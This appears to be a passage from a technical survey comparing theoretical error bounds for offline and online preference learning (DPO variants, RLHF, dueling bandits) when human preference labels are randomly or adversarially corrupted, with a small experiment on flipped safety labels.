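The learner does not need a separate model of the rewards. Suppose it maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model before preference training. The penalty is β times the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses of the new policy π. The best policy then satisfies

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

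The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so every policy implies a probability for every label. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these probabilities to fit the policy to the labels in one step.

Weng and colleagues analyse an offline and an online variant of this method. The offline variant comes from *SquareχPO* (2025) and replaces log u with u + log u, where u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The extra u is a form of pessimism because it penalises favouring responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

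In each round of the online algorithm, SquareXPO, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a label, and refits the policy to all the labels so far. An extra term in the objective lowers the probability of the reference responses. This is a form of optimism because it moves the policy towards responses it has sampled less often.

Both algorithms use a squared loss, so with labels of 1 and −1 and predictions between those values, one false label can change the loss by at most 4. The logarithmic loss of ordinary DPO has no such limit, and Weng and colleagues leave open whether this loss has similar guarantees under adversarial corruption.

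### The same floor for both learners

Weng and colleagues use the Huber model, so each label is corrupt with probability ε, independently of the others. Let n be the number of stored comparisons, T the number of online rounds, and Π a finite class of policies that contains the best one for the regularised objective. Without constants, the suboptimality bounds are

- **Offline:** κ(π*)·(√(log|Π|/n) + ε)
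- **Online:** κ_cov·(√(log(|Π|T)/T) + ε)

The factors κ(π*) and κ_cov measure coverage and the scale of the rewards. They are not the relative condition number κ.

For a policy class with d parameters, d roughly replaces log|Π|. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sampling and corruption terms are equal at about 200,000 comparisons for either learner when d = 20 and ε = 0.01. Coverage changes the size of the error but not this number, because the coverage factor multiplies both terms.

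The linear dependence on ε is the best possible, since it already appears in lower bounds for bandits, where the learner sees numerical rewards. The coverage factor may not have to multiply ε, however. If the learner estimated the result of each comparison separately, corruption would shift each estimate by at most about ε, no matter how rare the comparison.

### Concentrability and coverability

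The offline factor depends on the single-policy concentrability of the comparator π*,

Conc(π*) = the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π*.

The online factor depends on the coverability of the whole policy class,

Cov(Π) = min over distributions μ of the largest π(y)/μ(y) for any response y and any policy π in Π.

Coverability describes how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy in the class. It does not depend on which responses the reference policy gives. The full factors are

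κ(π*) = e^(2R)·(V/R)·√Conc(π*) and κ_cov = e^(2R)·(V + R)·log T·√Cov(Π),

where rewards lie between 0 and R, and V limits the rewards that the policies in Π can imply.

**Online exploration gives the smaller factor** when there are few responses to try but the dataset rarely contains the best one. Suppose the chatbot has four possible responses, and the reference policy gives the best one once in 10,000 times. For a policy that almost always gives the best response, Conc(π*) is about 10,000. Cov(Π) is at most 4, because μ can give each response a probability of 1/4. The square roots are therefore about 100 for offline training and at most 2 for online training.

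**A well-chosen dataset gives the smaller factor** when there are many responses but the reference policy favours the best one. Suppose there are 10,000 responses, and Π contains a policy for each that almost always gives that response. If the reference policy gives the best response half the time, Conc(π*) is about 2. Any μ must give some response a probability of at most 1/10,000, so Cov(Π) is about 10,000. The square roots of these two values are now about 1.4 and 100.

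The online bound is probably loose in the second example. SquareXPO starts from the reference policy and keeps drawing responses from it, but the bound does not shrink when the reference policy is already good.

The reward scale can matter more than either coverage factor, because the term e^(2R) grows from about 7 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. In the second example, with R = V = 5 and ε = 0.01, the offline error floor would be about 310, although no policy can lose more than 5.

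### Why the error is linear in ε

The earlier analysis in *SquareχPO* had √ε in place of ε. Weng and colleagues improve this without changing the algorithm.

Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 70 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.01, independent corruption can only move this rate to between 69.3 and 70.3 per cent. These limits are the same however often the comparison appears, because the adversary cannot concentrate its false labels on rare comparisons.

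With labels of 1 and −1, corruption shifts the average label for any comparison by at most 2ε. Weng and colleagues therefore treat the corrupted data as clean data from a slightly wrong model. The mean squared error from corruption is at most of order ε², and the suboptimality depends on the square root of this error, which is at most of order ε.

An adversary that chooses which labels to change could concentrate the changes on rare comparisons, as in robust value iteration. The root-mean-square error could then reach 2√ε. At ε = 0.01, this is 0.2, compared with 0.02 for independent corruption.

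How a firm collects its labels affects which corruption model is realistic. If 1 per cent of its annotators are hostile and it assigns comparisons at random, each comparison has about a 1 per cent chance of a false label, roughly as in the Huber model. If annotators choose their own comparisons, or someone edits the stored labels later, the false labels can all be on one topic.

*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) assumes that the preference probability may be wrong by up to ρ for every comparison, which includes independent corruption with ε = ρ. In the worst case, this error increases the training loss by ρβ times the average absolute difference in log(π/π_ref) between two responses from the current policy. The worst-case loss therefore penalises a policy for strongly favouring one of its own responses over another, relative to the reference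 policy. The paper proves that its method approaches a stationary point of this loss, but does not bound the policy's suboptimality.

### What the two bounds measure

The offline bound of Weng and colleagues measures expected reward, while the online bound measures expected reward minus the penalty for deviating from the reference policy. Adding β times the average of log(π*/π_ref) under π* converts the online bound to expected reward. In the first example, this average is about log 10,000 = 9.2, so the conversion adds about 0.09 when β = 0.01. A reference policy that rarely gives the best response therefore still affects the online learner, but only logarithmically.

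Neither squared loss contains ε, and Weng and colleagues describe the offline algorithm as not needing to know it. However, the β that gives their offline bound is proportional to the total estimation error, which includes ε. If sampling alone would give an error of 0.01 and ε is 0.05, setting β as if the data were clean roughly doubles the bound. The bound worsens further as the dataset grows, because the β for clean data shrinks towards zero. The exploration setting in the online proof also depends on ε.

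The main online result assumes an oblivious adversary, whose false labels in one round do not depend on the data from other rounds. The proof still works if the adversary uses the history to choose how it corrupts the next label. But chance must still determine whether it can corrupt that label, so the result does not cover a strong adversary that waits for the most useful comparisons to corrupt.

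### When the adversary chooses the offline labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let the adversary inspect the whole dataset and change up to εn labels. They assume that rewards are linear in d features. Apart from a factor exponential in the reward range, their RLHF method has an error of order

√(dκ)·(√ε + √(d/n)),

where κ is the relative condition number. With uniform coverage ξ, the corruption term becomes ε/ξ. The rates in ε are the same as those of Zhang and colleagues for numerical rewards.

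Here the coverage measures use the differences between the features of two responses. If the two responses in every stored pair have the same length, the labels contain no information about the effect of length, even if length varies from pair to pair.

Zhou and colleagues prove a similar √ε bound for a version of DPO, but the bound requires the data to cover every policy in the class well. Their RLHF method is pessimistic, so it needs the data to cover only one good policy. Standard DPO has no penalty for uncertainty, and SquareχPO fixes this with an extra term.

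*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* studies a linear MDP with H steps in which the attacker may rewrite both trajectories and labels. The learner first estimates the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood, alternating between fitting the rewards and leaving out the fraction ε of records that fit worst. If the data have uniform coverage, the learner can then run R-LSVI on the estimated rewards, with an error almost linear in ε.

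When the data cover only one good policy, the learner must also find the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. This search requires the slope of the best policy's value with respect to the rewards, but R-LSVI returns only the value, with an error of order √ε. Estimating the slope from differences between such values raises the final error to order ε^(1/4). A new subroutine also returns the average features that the policy visits, which give the slope directly. This reduces the final error to order √ε, but under a different coverage condition.

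*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends this to several agents, each of which labels every pair of trajectories separately. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The error is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. Under uniform coverage, the bound on this error is almost linear in ε and grows in proportion to the number of agents. The √ε bound requires data that cover the equilibrium and every change of policy by a single agent, since otherwise the learner could not tell whether an agent would gain by deviating. Finding the equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, but a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, can be found in quasi-polynomial time with the same √ε rate.

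### When the adversary sees each online comparison

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study an online learner that chooses two actions in each round and receives one label. A strong adversary sees both actions and the true label, and may flip up to C labels in total. Their algorithm gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, as CW-OFUL does for numerical rewards. Its regret is of order

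(d√T + dC)/m,

where m is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. Di and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound.

The error floor is therefore of order dε, apart from the slope factor, as in linear bandits with numerical rewards. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that online preference learning becomes exactly a linear bandit with corrupted rewards when one response is always the same and the preference probability is linear in the reward difference.

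Corruption adds less regret if the adversary must act before it sees the learner's choice. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) considers K actions and an adversary that alters the table of preference probabilities in advance. Corruption then adds a term of order C to the regret, without a factor of K.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends the result for a strong adversary to multi-step problems. After each episode, an annotator compares the learner's trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. When the learner knows the transition probabilities and maximises expected return, the regret again has the form (d√T + dC)/m. In a tabular problem with unknown transitions, learning them adds a term of order H(SA + S√(AT)). This term does not contain C, because the adversary can falsify only labels.

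Ni and Lai also consider learners that maximise the average return over the worst outcomes. For the worst 10 per cent, the sampling term in the bound grows by a factor of √10, but the corruption term grows tenfold. An error that affects only those outcomes counts ten times as much as it would in the overall average.

The following table compares how the error floor depends on ε, leaving out d, H and the factors for coverage and reward scale.

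| Result | Learner | What the adversary can corrupt | Coverage | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Offline | Each label with probability ε | One good policy | ε |
| Weng and colleagues | Online | Each label with probability ε | From exploration | ε |
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Offline | Any share ε of labels | One good policy | √ε |
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Offline | Any share ε of labels | Uniform | ε |
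| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | Offline | Any share ε of labels | Every policy | √ε |
| *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using R-LSVI | Offline | Any share ε of records | One good policy | ε^(1/4) |
| Di and colleagues | Online | Any share ε of labels, after seeing them | From exploration | ε |

The offline rate of √ε is an upper bound that may not be tight under partial coverage, so the offline and online rows with one good policy and a chosen share of labels don't establish that online learning improves √ε to ε.

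### A test with randomly flipped safety labels

Weng and colleagues tested offline learning on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts with two responses each and safety labels. They flipped each preference label with probability 0.38, a standard way to protect annotators' privacy, rather than letting an adversary corrupt the labels.

They selected 1,697 pairs in which exactly one response was marked safe. They used 1,442 of these to train GPT2-large, a small language model, to prefer the safe response, and kept 170 prompts for evaluation. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, then compared the trained model's responses with those from before preference training. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B preferred the trained model's responses, averaged over five sets of random flips.

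| Loss function | Win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss that models the flips | 61.45% | 2.81 |
| Log loss with corrected labels | 61.95% | 2.50 |
| Squared loss with corrected labels | 61.64% | 2.25 |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. This is consistent with the theory, in which all three losses have the same rate under random flips. No run used unflipped labels, so the test does not measure how much the flips reduce performance.

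Random flips at a known rate are much easier to handle than adversarial corruption. Flipping 38 per cent of the labels shrinks the average label for each comparison to about a quarter of its true value, which the learner can undo by multiplying by about 4. This correction also magnifies the noise, so the learner needs about 17 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, but the error still goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows.
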